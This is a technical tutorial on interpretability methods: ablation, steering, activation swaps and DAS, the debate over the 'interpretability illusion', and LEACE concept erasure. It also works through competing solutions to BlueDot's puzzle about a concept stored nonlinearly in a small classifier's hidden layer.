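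A second experiment avoided both problems. A network read two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and decided whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random position in a random half of the strings. The network did the task perfectly, and a probe could tell with 90.3% accuracy whether a new string contained a "c". Each letter changes a recurrent network's state, and undoing the change probably wouldn't have lowered this network's training loss. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, so small layers may carry less irrelevant information.

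### Replacing values

An ablation needs an uninformative replacement value, and it is not obvious which value that is. The usual choices are zero, the unit's mean, and its value on another input. The table shows the XOR network's output after we replace $h_2$ with each of these:

| Input | No edit | Zero | Mean (0.25) | Value from input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
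| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| (1, 1) | 0.007 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.007 |

Zero works well here because $h_2$ is already zero unless both inputs are 1. It would be a poor choice for $h_1$, where zero means that neither input is 1, and it was also a poor choice for the detectors in the MNIST challenge.

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean preserves the unit's average contribution, but the unit may never take that value. No input gives $h_2 = 0.25$, and setting $h_2$ to this value puts the network's output on the decision boundary for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

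A unit can always take a value copied from another input, but that value may not occur together with the rest of the activation vector. For example, when we give input (0, 1) the $h_2$ of input (1, 1), the activation vector becomes (1, 1), which no input produces. The copied value also carries everything else the unit encodes, so it is best to copy from an input that differs only in the concept.

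An ablation can also miss a concept that the network uses. If two units carry the same information and the output needs only one of them, ablating either one alone doesn't change the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that some normally inactive parts of language models take over when another part is ablated. So we should also ablate units in groups before concluding that the network doesn't use a concept.

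### Moving a point along a direction

Ablation tests what happens without a concept. We can test a more specific prediction by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the network uses the concept along $d$, positive and negative steps should push the output in opposite directions, and larger steps should have more effect until the output saturates.

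The direction that best detects a concept may be the wrong one to move the activations along. In the earlier example with units $c+n$ and $n$, the probe weights (1, −1) cancel the unrelated variation $n$ and recover the concept $c$. But adding (1, −1) to the activation vector gives $c+n+1$ and $n-1$, which amounts to raising $c$ by 2 and lowering $n$ by 1. If the network's output then changes, we can't tell which of the two caused it. Adding (1, 0) changes only $c$. This is the direction of the difference between the class means, provided that $n$ has the same average in both classes.

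Large steps can also take the point far outside the region that real inputs produce, so steps no larger than the distance between the class means are a sensible starting point.

### Swapping part of the vector between inputs

A swap avoids having to choose a step size. We run the network on a base input and a source input, then give the base's vector the source's position along a direction $v$ of length 1:

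$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The correction leaves every component perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. To correct several directions at once, we make them perpendicular to each other and apply the same correction along each.

Swaps can test a complete hypothesis about how the network works. Suppose we think the XOR network computes OR (at least one input is 1) and AND (both inputs are 1), then outputs 1 when OR is true and AND is false. If $h_2$ stores the AND, swapping it should give the output for the base's OR and the source's AND. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, that OR and that AND are both true, so the output should be 0. The network's sum is 10 − 20 − 5 = −15, which gives an output of almost exactly 0.

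The prediction is correct for all 16 combinations of base and source, so the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of correct predictions, is 100%. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use this accuracy to measure how faithfully a hypothesised algorithm describes a network.

A swap can also show that a network barely uses a very clear pattern. In a 2026 experiment on a small network, training pushed some of the hidden layer's coordinates onto a chosen three-dimensional shape. Position on the shape separated the two classes with an AUC above 0.999. But swapping in the other class's position moved the output's logit (its value before the sigmoid) by only about 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the shape. A change of 0.04 moves a probability of 50% to 51%. The rest of the network had learned to classify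 the inputs almost entirely without the shape.

### Learning which subspace to swap

If we don't know which directions to swap, we can search for them. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this in 2023. We choose a hypothesised algorithm, one of its variables, and the number of directions $k$ that might store it. DAS then looks for a matrix $V$ with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1 that minimises

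$$\sum_{(b,s)} L\Big(F\big(h_b+VV^\top(h_s-h_b)\big),\; y_{b\leftarrow s}\Big)$$

Here $b$ is the base input, $s$ is the source, and $F$ is the part of the network after the edited layer. The target $y_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the algorithm's output for the base when the variable is set to its value on the source. The loss $L$, such as cross-entropy, measures how far the network's output is from this target. Gradient descent adjusts only $V$, while the network's weights stay fixed.

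DAS can find variables that no single unit stores. Wu and colleagues describe a simple network trained to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or neither does. DAS showed that it computed the intermediate comparisons exactly, but stored them across combinations of units.

Because DAS chooses directions for their effect on the output, we should measure that effect on new pairs of inputs. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, and found that overfitting was a concern when the training sentences used only a few names. DAS also searches only linear subspaces, and a later section covers what happens when the map can be nonlinear.

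### Swaps that work through dormant directions

Swapping activations along a direction can change the output exactly as predicted even if that direction doesn't normally carry the information to the output. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units have activations $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is $0 + 0 + x$. The third unit carries the number to the output. The first also contains the number but is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but its activation is always zero.

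With a base of $x=1$ and a source of $x=5$, swapping along the sum of the first two directions, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, changes the base's vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The swap appears to have transferred the number, although it did not change the third unit. The difference between the two inputs along this direction came from the first unit, and the swap moved part of it into the second unit, which the output depends on.

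Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model should complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The team used DAS to find two directions for the signal. One was in the residual stream after layer 8, and the other was among the hidden units of layer 8's feed-forward block, which seemed to contribute little to the task.

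They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction brings the average preference to zero, and a larger one makes the model prefer the wrong name on average. The "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output or, for the residual stream, on the three main heads that use the signal.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
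|---|---|---|
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |

The direction in the residual stream passes these checks. The one in the feed-forward block loses most of its effect when the part of it that can't affect the output is removed, and swapping the whole block slightly increases the preference for the correct name. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

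They found the same effect when the model recalls facts. Swapping activations along one direction could make GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark, but the change disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This could explain why methods for editing facts in language models also work at layers that don't seem to store the fact.

Wu and colleagues object to calling these effects an "illusion" and regard them as facts about distributed representations. They argue that the test for an illusion would also reject the direction (0, 0, 1) in the copying network, which everyone agrees is good. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction seems to fail the test.

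This calculation depends on the length of the remainder. The swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5 again, so the good direction passes. But $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ passes the rescaled test too, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and removing the disconnected part of either vector leaves a multiple of that direction. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer's axes can make the two directions exchange roles.

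Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The swap in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on another language model, interchange accuracy was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component rarely changes an answer alone, but that three components with an effect of about 50% would do so reliably.

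I find the result with random weights the most convincing. If DAS can find an effective direction in a block with random weights, finding one in the trained block is poor evidence that training stored the concept there, whether or not we call the effect an illusion.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places that all the information has to pass through, such as the residual stream. This isn't a guarantee, because the hidden layer of the copying network is such a place and the swap there was still misleading. In a small network, we can also compare the edited activations with those that real inputs produce. The misleading swap set the second unit to 2, although that unit is zero for every input.

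### Erasing a concept

Swaps move a concept from one input to another, while erasure tries to remove it from the layer for all inputs. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every class. This holds for any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as the logistic loss.

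Half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, the fact that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. Within each class, the probe's average loss is therefore at least its loss at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean $\mu$, a constant score of $w\cdot\mu+b$ does at least as well as the probe.

For the converse, suppose a constant guess is optimal for the logistic loss with two classes. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ must then be zero at $w=0$. With a share $p$ of positive examples, and $b$ set so that the probe always predicts probability $p$, this slope is

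$$p(1-p)(\mu_0-\mu_1)$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the class means. It is zero only if they are equal.

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy or AUC. Suppose four positive examples lie at 1, 1, 1 and −3 on a line and four negative ones lie at 0. Both classes have mean 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly. A probe fitted with the logistic loss would still give every example the same score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure, so this AUC is no evidence that the erasure will work on new data.

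LEACE makes the class means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, removes the direction between the class means, and undoes the rescaling. In the example with $c+n$ and $n$, it estimates $c$ as the difference between the units and subtracts it from the first, leaving $(n, n)$. Setting the first unit to zero would also equalise the means, but it would delete $n$ from that unit. If the units are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, LEACE only subtracts each point's component along the concept direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept by steering works this way.

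LEACE leaves any nonlinear code in place. For the XOR inputs, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE changes nothing and the network still computes XOR perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable in general. Training a network to defeat one probe isn't reliable either. When Ravichander and colleagues tried this with the letter "c", that probe's accuracy fell to 49%, but a new probe trained afterwards reached 94.5%.

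After erasure, a concept can also remain linearly readable within a subgroup. In the unbalanced news sentences, football accounts for 80% of those that mention a country and 20% of the others. Suppose that along some direction, football sentences average $f$ and the rest average $o$, whether or not they mention a country. The means for sentences with and without a country are then $0.8f+0.2o$ and $0.2f+0.8o$, which are equal only if $f=o$. Erasure makes the two means equal, so a direction that still separates the subjects afterwards must also separate "country" from "no country" within at least one of them. He et al. prove the same result for any two associated binary labels. They also found such leftover information in all four image models they tested, using 85 pairs of labels for photographs of faces. Balancing the subjects before fitting the erasure avoids the problem.

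To test whether language models use information about parts of speech, Belrose and colleagues erased all linear information about them at every layer. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, but stayed at 0.69 when they erased random subspaces of the same size. An older method that also removes all the linear information raised the loss to 3.24, so much of that method's effect must come from damage to other information.

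Even LEACE may do more than remove the concept. Using it to remove parts of speech from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model raised the loss to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting words by their frequency alone. A model that had lost only information about parts of speech shouldn't do worse than one that ignores the context.

The choice of method also affects which layer seems important. In BERT, another language model, using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from one layer at a time had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. An older erasure method had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17.

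### What to measure

It is best to report the change in the target output's logit as well as how many answers change. In GPT-2, the swap in the feed-forward block removed almost half of the preference for the correct name but changed few answers. For a swap, we can divide the change in the logit by the difference between the source's and base's unedited logits. A value of 1 means that the swap transferred the whole difference. We should test both directions, from "country" to "no country" and back, because an edit that acts like an ablation might only lower the score.

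We also need to measure the other outputs. If an edit to "mentions a country" changes the scores for unrelated labels as much as the score for the target label, it has probably damaged the layer in general. To check this, we can divide the change in the target logit by the average absolute change in the other logits. If the network has only one output, we can instead check that the edit has no effect on inputs where the hypothesis predicts none. In the XOR network, for example, changing $h_2$ should never change the answer for (0, 0).

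Finally, we should repeat the edit along random directions, because almost any direction has some effect. In a last hidden layer with 64 units, a step along a random direction typically changes an output's logit by about an eighth as much as an equally long step along that output's weight vector. The concept's direction should have a larger effect than nearly all of, say, 200 random ones. The random edits should move the points as far on average as the original edit does, since an ablation along a direction with little variance barely changes anything. If DAS found the direction, random directions are too weak a comparison, and we should instead use the best direction that the same search finds after we randomise the layer's weights.

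## A worked case: a concept that no linear probe can read

In 2026, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, challenged people to explain a small network that recognises eight concepts in short texts, in *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. At one layer, seven of the concepts are linearly separable and one is not. Participants had to find the exception and describe how the layer stores it. BlueDot built the network to have this property, so the puzzle can't show how often ordinary training produces it. But more than 100 people solved the puzzle, and some published their methods, so we can compare what different tests reveal about the same layer.

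One published solution describes the code as distance from the centre of a plane (called the plane analysis below), another as magnitude along the direction for a different concept, food (the food-axis analysis), and a third as an XOR with food (the XOR analysis).

### The network and the layer

The network begins with a pretrained sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose weights stay fixed and which turns each text into 384 numbers. A feed-forward network with five layers of weights then predicts eight yes/no labels: whether the text contains a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and its sentiment. A text can have more than one label, so "Should I eat pizza?" is both a question and a mention of food. The network predicts each label with over 95% accuracy.

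The solvers call this layer "hidden 2", "h2" or "the second layer". According to *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a…*, another participant's write-up, the puzzle's diagram places it at the output of the third ReLU, with one more hidden layer, "hidden 3", before the output. The names therefore count from zero, and this 64-unit layer is the third of four hidden layers.

Only the fourth hidden layer, which feeds the output units directly, has to make all eight concepts almost linearly separable.

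### Comparing a linear and a nonlinear probe

For each concept, the food-axis analysis trained a linear probe (a logistic regression) and a nonlinear probe (a small network with its own hidden layer) on the third layer's activations. For seven concepts, both probes had AUCs between 0.995 and 1.000, and the two AUCs for each concept differed by at most 0.001. For "mentions a country", the linear probe's AUC was 0.487 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.987.

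The layer still contains information about country, even though a linear probe can't read it. The later layers receive only this layer's output, and the network still labels country correctly about 96% of the time. When a concept is one of the network's outputs, we can therefore tell from the network's accuracy that the information is present, before we train a nonlinear probe.

The XOR analysis tracked the concept of country through the network's hidden layers. A linear probe for country was 99% accurate at the second layer, 43% at the third and 96% at the fourth. Probes for every other concept were more than 97% accurate at the third layer. Probing only the second and fourth layers would have missed the drop for country.

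### Ruling out a combination of labels

A simple explanation would be that the country label duplicates some combination of the other labels. For example, if a text mentioned a country exactly when it mentioned either food or a person but not both, the layer could store food and person linearly, and the next layer could combine them.

The food-axis analysis checked this by computing the XOR, AND and OR of all 21 pairs of the other labels. The best of these 63 combinations agreed with the country label 51.2% of the time and the worst 48.6%, so reversing a combination doesn't help either. A later table in the same analysis gives the number of texts as 1,500. With that many, chance alone would typically move each figure by about 1.3 percentage points.

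This rules out a label that repeats other labels, but not a layer that stores an independent concept in combination with another one, because a table of labels doesn't show how the activations are arranged.

### Three inconclusive tests

The solvers also tried PCA. In the plane analysis, the first two components gave a blob with no clear structure. In the food-axis analysis, a PCA plot showed no clean separation, but the country texts were closer to the middle and the rest were more spread out. Both readings are reasonable, because the plot contained a real pattern but the variance from the other seven concepts blurred it. A curved boundary fitted to the first two components had an AUC of 0.86.

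The food-axis analysis next tested whether the country texts form a single cluster with the rest around it. It computed each class's mean and assigned every point to the class with the nearer mean. This gave the right answer 49.5% of the time, and the analysis concluded that the country texts have no common centre. The test can't support that conclusion, because it is a linear classifier in disguise. If the class means are $\mu_1$ for country and $\mu_0$ for the rest, then

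$$\lVert h-\mu_0\rVert^2-\lVert h-\mu_1\rVert^2=2(\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot h+\lVert\mu_0\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2$$

The $\lVert h\rVert^2$ terms cancel, which leaves a flat boundary. If the country texts formed a ball and the others a shell around it, both means would be at the centre of the ball and this test would still score about 50%. We should instead score each point by its distance from one fixed centre, such as the mean of all the texts.

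The length of the activation vector did better. As a score for country, it had an AUC of 0.21, which means that vectors for country texts are usually shorter. Reversing the score gives 0.79. Length is distance from the origin, which is not the centre of the points, since a ReLU layer has no negative activations. It still contains some of the signal because of an identity that holds for any class with mean $\mu$:

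$$\text{average of }\lVert h\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\text{total variance}$$

If two classes have the same mean, the more compact class has the smaller average squared length. But all 64 units contribute to the length, including those that vary for reasons unrelated to country.

### A quadratic probe and its eigenvalues

A quadratic probe adds the squares and products of the coordinates to a linear probe's score:

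$$s(z)=z^\top A z+w\cdot z+b$$

Here $A$ is a symmetric matrix, and $z$ contains the coordinates of the point. To fit the probe, we compute every square $z_i^2$ and every product $z_iz_j$, add them to the inputs, and run an ordinary logistic regression. We then put the coefficient of each square on the diagonal of $A$ and split the coefficient of each product equally between $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$.

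All 64 units would give 2,080 squares and pairwise products, so the food-axis analysis first reduced the activations to eight PCA components, which give only 36. The AUC was 0.973 with eight components and 0.99 with about 12, slightly higher than the nonlinear probe's 0.987.

We can read off the shape of a quadratic probe's boundary, which is its advantage over a small neural network. The eigenvectors of $A$ are perpendicular axes, and moving a distance $t$ from zero along an axis with eigenvalue $\lambda$ adds $\lambda t^2$ to the score, plus the linear term's contribution. If the eigenvalue is negative, moving far enough in either direction makes "country" less likely. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the region classified as "country" is the inside of an ellipsoid. If the signs are mixed, the boundary is an open surface such as a saddle or a hyperboloid. If one negative eigenvalue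 dominates, the region is close to a slab between two parallel flat boundaries.

The eight eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. The largest in absolute value is more than three times the next, which suggests a slab. But an eigenvalue depends on the scale of its axis, so a large one may have little effect if the points hardly vary along that axis. Testing the axis by itself, as the food-axis analysis did, can check for this. Position along this axis alone, with the probe's squared term, predicted country with an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.972 for all eight axes.

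This axis, converted back into a direction in the 64-dimensional activation space, had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe for food. Among the probes for the other six concepts, the highest similarity in absolute value was 0.38, for number. The square of each text's position along the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976, although no squared term had been fitted to that direction.

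Whether one of these texts mentions food is nearly independent of whether it mentions a country. Of the 1,500 texts, 365 mention both, 381 only a country, 386 only food and 368 neither. The layer therefore isn't using food as a substitute for country.

### Letting a probe choose the projection

The plane analysis used a probe of the form $g(Wh)$ to get a clearer view than PCA gave. The matrix $W$ reduces the 64 activations $h$ to $k$ numbers, and a small nonlinear network $g$ predicts country from them. Gradient descent adjusts $W$ and $g$ together, so it searches for the $k$-dimensional projection from which $g$ can best predict country. If accuracy stays high when $k$ is 2, we can plot that projection.

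| What the nonlinear probe receives | Accuracy for country |
|---|---|
| All 64 units | 96.7% |
| Seven selected units | 96.3% |
| A learned projection to two dimensions | 97.3% |
| A learned projection to one dimension | 94.7% |

The seven units came from an earlier attempt that penalised the probe for each unit it used. Two learned dimensions work at least as well as the whole layer. Their 0.6-point lead over all 64 units shouldn't mean much, since the projection can only discard information.

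A learned projection can distort distances. The two rows of $W$ needn't be perpendicular or equally long, because $g$ can compensate for any stretching. Here they met at an angle of 61 degrees and had different lengths, so a circle in the activation space would have looked like an ellipse in the plot. Before distances were interpreted, the rows were replaced, using QR decomposition, with two perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same plane.

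In the corrected plot, country texts formed four small clusters near the centre, and the other texts were further out. Colouring the points by other concepts showed why there were four clusters. A point's angle around the centre predicted food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%. Country texts could instead be separated from the others by their distance from the centre.

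### Reconciling the three descriptions

The three descriptions largely agree, which is easiest to see on a single line. Suppose the layer places every text at one of four positions along the food direction:

| Text mentions | Position | Distance from 0 | Food sign | Position × food sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 3 | − | 3 |
| A country | −1 | 1 | − | 1 |
| A country and food | +1 | 1 | + | 1 |
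| Food | +3 | 3 | + | 3 |

The sign of a text's position shows whether it mentions food, so food is linearly separable. Country texts are at distance 1 from the centre and the others are at distance 3. The food-axis analysis measures this distance as magnitude along the line, and the plane analysis as distance from a centre.

Adding a country moves the position down from +3 to +1 in texts that mention food and up from −3 to −1 in the others, so the effect of country changes sign with food. The XOR analysis found the direction that separates food texts that mention a country from those that don't, then multiplied every text's position along it by the food sign. This raised a linear probe's accuracy from 43% to 93%. In the table, each position has the same sign as food, so multiplying by the food sign gives the same numbers as taking the distance.

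We can write the position as a formula. Let $f$ be +1 if the text mentions food and −1 if it doesn't, and let $c$ be +1 or −1 for country in the same way. Then

$$x=2f-fc,\qquad x^2=5-4c$$

The product $fc$ is −1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present, so it is the XOR of food and country. The position is a weighted sum of food and this XOR, with no separate term for country. Squaring the position cancels $f$ and leaves a number that depends only on country.

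When a linear probe fails, a quick check is to refit it within each group defined by another concept. Here, one threshold separates country perfectly among food texts, and another does so among the rest. A cross-condition test would also reveal the problem, since a probe trained only on food texts would rank every positive below every negative among the non-food texts, giving an AUC of 0.

### What equal means rule out

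In the four-cluster example, the two country clusters average 0, and so do the other two. If the clusters are equal in size, logistic regression can't improve on a constant guess, by the equal-means theorem, so it sets the weight on $x$ to zero and has an AUC of 0.5. Any other weight would also give 0.5, because both country clusters lie between the other two.

A linear classifier can perfectly separate two classes only along a direction in which their means differ. If all the country points are on one side of a hyperplane and all the others are on the opposite side, the two class means must be on opposite sides too. The XOR analysis applies this condition to separation in general, but a hyperplane can be useful without being perfect. Answering "no country" whenever $x>2$ and "country" otherwise gets three of the four clusters right, which is 75% accuracy.

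Logistic regression does not find this threshold, although it is the most accurate one, because of the cluster at −3. Those texts mention no country, but they are on the "country" side, five units from the boundary, and the logistic loss penalises misclassified texts more heavily the farther they are from the boundary. Squaring the position gives 1 for texts that mention a country and 9 for the rest, so a threshold at 5 separates them without error.

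A histogram of the points along a direction, coloured by label, can show a pattern like this immediately. In the XOR analysis, such histograms showed the country texts in the middle, with the other texts on both sides.

### Accuracies below chance

Two of the solutions reported linear probes that did worse than guessing. In the plane analysis, accuracy averaged about 44.5% over ten training runs, and in the XOR analysis it was 43%. With around 1,500 test texts, chance in which texts were chosen is unlikely to explain accuracy this far below 50% on its own.

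One possible cause is that the classes have equal means but uneven distributions. Suppose half of the country texts are at −1 and half at +1, while two thirds of the other texts are at +1.5 and one third are at −3. Both classes have mean 0. If the country mean in the training sample is very slightly higher by chance, logistic regression predicts "country" above a boundary close to 0. It then gets half of the country texts right but only a third of the others, for an accuracy of 42% even on its own training data. If the country mean had been very slightly lower, the predictions would have reversed and the accuracy would have been 58%.

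The train-test split can also contribute, as it did in Marks's experiments on a small, balanced dataset. If the two class means are equal over the whole dataset, a chance difference between them in the training set tends to reverse in the test set.

New texts would help distinguish the two causes. Reversing the probe's answers on them should still give about 57% accuracy if the shape of the classes is responsible, but about 50% if the split is. Retraining from ten random seeds doesn't help if the training texts stay the same, because the loss is convex and every run approaches the same solution.

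### What the second dimension adds

One learned dimension gives 94.7% accuracy, and adding a second raises it to 97.3%, which nearly halves the errors. To see why the second dimension helps, suppose sentiment occupies the second axis the way food occupies the first. The four combinations of food and sentiment then put country texts at $(\pm1,\pm1)$ and other texts at $(\pm3,\pm3)$, the corners of two nested squares. A corner's direction from the centre gives food and sentiment, and its distance gives country. The plot shows the same four inner clusters.

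Without noise, either axis alone would be enough to predict country, since each separates ±1 from ±3. With noise, the second axis helps because it provides another measurement of the same label. For example, a text at 2 on the food axis is halfway between the two groups, but if it is at 2.8 on the other axis, it probably doesn't mention a country.

The two-dimensional picture also shows why "XOR with food" is an incomplete description: country has the same relation to sentiment along the second axis. The two axes are not equally important, though. The quadratic probe's two main eigenvalues were −8.47 and −2.58, whereas they would be equal for a pair of perfect nested squares with equal noise.

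### Testing whether the network uses the plane

To test whether the network uses the plane that the nonlinear probe found, the plane analysis edited the position in that plane and left the other 62 dimensions unchanged.

It first moved activations to many positions across the plane and recorded the network's answers. The network predicted "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" outside it. Suppose the later layers worked out country by combining the position with a separate copy of food stored elsewhere in the layer. Moving a food text from +3 to −3 without changing that copy would then change the answer to "country", because the position times the food sign would be −3, which is on the "country" side of the threshold at 2. A network that uses distance would still answer "no country", which is consistent with the ellipse. XOR with food describes how the texts are arranged,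 but distance better describes what the later layers compute from them.

The analysis then moved each text towards or away from the centre without changing its angle:

| Edit | Country answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Move a text without a country inwards | 82.1% |
| Move a text with a country outwards | 99.2% |

The answers for the other seven concepts changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. Inward moves may have succeeded less often because they have to end inside the ellipse, while outward moves only have to go far enough.

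In a further test that didn't use the probe, the plane analysis computed the gradient of the network's country output with respect to the 64 activations for each text. Across all the texts, two dimensions held 97.3% of the variation in these gradients, so the country output's sensitivity to the activations lies almost entirely in a plane.

This plane overlapped with the probe's plane by 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes in 64 dimensions score about 0.18. If the measure is the root mean square of the cosines of the angles between the planes, which would give 0.18 for random planes, a score of 0.757 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. Probes trained from other seeds overlapped less, and the weaker ones scored about 0.33. The gradients are therefore a better guide to the directions the network uses than a single trained probe.

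The XOR analysis also used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the layer that causally affects the network's outputs. Swapping texts' positions along that direction flipped the outputs.

The plane analysis also replaced every text's position in the probe's plane with the average position, and accuracy on country fell to 50.1%. The average lies near the centre of the plane, where the network answers "country". Giving that answer for every text would be right about half the time, which is consistent with the measured accuracy. The ablation therefore supports only the conclusion that nothing outside the plane could override the "country" answer from the centre. The plane analysis went further and concluded that no usable copy of country remains outside the plane. To find out whether the other 62 dimensions contain information about country, we would need to train a new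 probe on them.

The other seven concepts lost at most about two percentage points in this ablation, even though the angle in the plane predicts food and sentiment so well. The network must therefore also be able to read food and sentiment elsewhere in the layer. If a separate copy of $f$ is available, a linear probe can compute $2f-x$, which equals $fc$. The probe should then be able to detect whether a text mentions exactly one of food and a country, even though no linear probe can reliably detect whether it mentions a country.

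### How the ReLU removes the linear copy

The plane analysis also showed that country stops being linearly readable at the third layer's ReLU. Just before the ReLU, a linear probe could still read it well, and almost all of that signal was in 53 of the 64 units. A linear probe on these 53 units alone had an accuracy of 98.1%, while one on the remaining 11 had 47.6%. The weighted sums of the 53 units were negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU set them to zero and deleted the linear copy of country.

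Classifying texts by distance from the centre of the plane gave 93.1% accuracy before the third layer's ReLU and 94.8% after it, so the distance code existed before the ReLU. The weighted sums are an affine function of the second hidden layer's activations, so that layer must already contain both the linear copy and the plane. The third layer's ReLU left the distance code as the only readable form of the concept.

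The silent units also explain why the quadratic probe stopped improving at about 12 PCA components. If 53 units are almost always zero, nearly all of the variation in the layer lies in the other 11 dimensions.

The fourth hidden layer then turns distance back into a linear code. On the line with four clusters, the two ReLU units that explained the V in the MNIST network are enough. With $u=\max(0,\,x-1)$ and $v=\max(0,\,-x-1)$, the sum $u+v$ is 2 at −3 and +3, and 0 at −1 and +1, so a single threshold on this sum separates country from the rest. In a plane, two units cover only two directions, so the network uses more. In the plane analysis, each of the 16 fourth-layer units that matter most for country stays at zero on one side of a line across the plane and becomes more active as a point moves further past the line. The active sides face outwards in different directions, so the units' total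 activity roughly measures distance from the centre. The lines are unevenly spaced, which helps explain why the boundary is an ellipse and not a circle.

The food-axis analysis suggests that the network combined food and country on one axis because it was short of directions, which it calls superposition. A shortage seems unlikely in a layer with 64 units and eight concepts, where 53 of the units are almost always silent. Country also had an accurate linear code immediately before the ReLU. The plane analysis suggests instead that BlueDot trained the network to defeat linear probes at this particular layer. That would explain why the linear copy disappears only there, because training would have rewarded the network for keeping the 53 silent units' sums below zero.

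## Other nonlinear codes, and concepts that only looked nonlinear

BlueDot built its network so that a linear probe would fail to find one concept, but ordinary training can also produce codes that linear probes miss. Small recurrent networks can store every symbol in a list along the same few directions, and language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The best-known code thought to be nonlinear came from a network trained on the board game Othello, but researchers found that it was linear when they changed the labels.

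### Symbols stored at different sizes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks to read a list of up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat it. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one symbol at a time and update a single hidden vector. When a network starts repeating the list, that vector is its only record of it. As the network repeats the list, it receives each symbol it outputs as its next input. The smallest networks, with 48 hidden units, repeated 95% of the lists without error, and networks with 128 or more units repeated practically all of them.

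The smallest networks seem to use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs in the list, and to encode its position in the size of its contribution. A linear code for this task would instead give each position its own set of directions.

We can see how this works with two symbols, A and B, and two hidden units. Let A contribute (1, 0) and B contribute (0, 1), and multiply the contribution of the second symbol in the list by 0.4:

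| List | Hidden vector | After subtracting the first symbol |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (1.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| A B | (1, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| B A | (0.4, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| B B | (0, 1.4) | (0, 0.4) |

The larger of the two numbers gives the first symbol. The network outputs that symbol, receives it back as input and subtracts its vector, which leaves the second symbol's number as the larger one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off each layer to reach the next. They also trained a toy model with the same factor of 0.4, and it repeated every test list correctly in all five training runs. For longer lists, the factor has to be below 0.5. At 0.4, all the later symbols together contribute at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67, which is less than the first symbol's contribution of 1.

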